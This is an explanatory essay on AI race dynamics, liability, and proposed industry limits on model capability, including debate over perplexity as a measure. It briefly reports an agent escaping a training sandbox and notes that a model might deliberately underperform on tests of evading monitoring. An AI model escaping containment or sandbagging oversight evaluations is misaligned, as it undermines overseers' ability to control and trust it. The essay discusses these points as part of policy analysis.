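Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. It therefore chooses full safety when it is far ahead and takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead. The risk falls when skill matters more, which the model represents with a higher μ. With two teams that know only their own capability and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 67% to 8%.

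Racing can leave every team worse off. With two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 and no information, both choose s = 0.5 and each has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose full safety. But if one team then secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82, it would raise its own expected value to 0.54 and reduce the other team's to 0.33. Both teams would therefore benefit from an agreement to choose full safety if each could check that the other was keeping it.

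The model can't show that caution lowers performance, because it assumes this by subtracting a team's safety from its score. It also assumes a single race with one winner, and teams that judge their own risks correctly. Companies that sell chatbots year after year are in a different position, since several can prosper at once and customers can leave after a bad experience. The model fits better if the first company to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could close.

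### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability can give a developer a financial reason to be cautious by charging it for losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the betting example, liability raises the share of each loss that the gambler pays, which lowers the gambler's best stake.

Liability works only up to what the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss in court is at most $100 million, a hundredth of that. Liability should therefore work best against frequent, moderate harms. Rare, enormous harms seem to require rules that apply before the harm happens.

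In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, and that a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a race to the bottom is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time.

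In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks and calls them the key step for verifying any commitment. They address the problem of a team secretly lowering its safety.

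Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how strong the competitive pressure is, because a company would probably accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too, though there may be other reasons to begin with a short trial.

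### Agreed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies jointly limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared limits. It paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

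These limits would apply to how capable a model is, not to how cautiously it plans, but they could still help cautious designs indirectly. If every company had to stop at the same capability level until it could monitor its models, a company that spent time on safety would lose less of its lead.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the race model, an agreement like that would give each team a reason to cheat.

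Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Perplexity, like the closely related pretraining loss, measures only the result of pretraining.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure the week before, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

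Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Loss is also easy to game, because a company could change its training at almost no expense to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

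Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could lead to more training on flawed proxy rewards.

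Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that figure carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the figure would carry over, especially if a cap made every company concentrate on the later stages of training. OpenAI's history suggests those stages can matter even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came after pretraining.

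Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where competitors stand usually makes a race more dangerous unless they also have an agreement. But companies can't enforce a common limit without measuring one another's AI models.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all four. A model might still do badly on purpose when tested on evading monitoring, so evaluators would also need to see how the company trained and tested the model.
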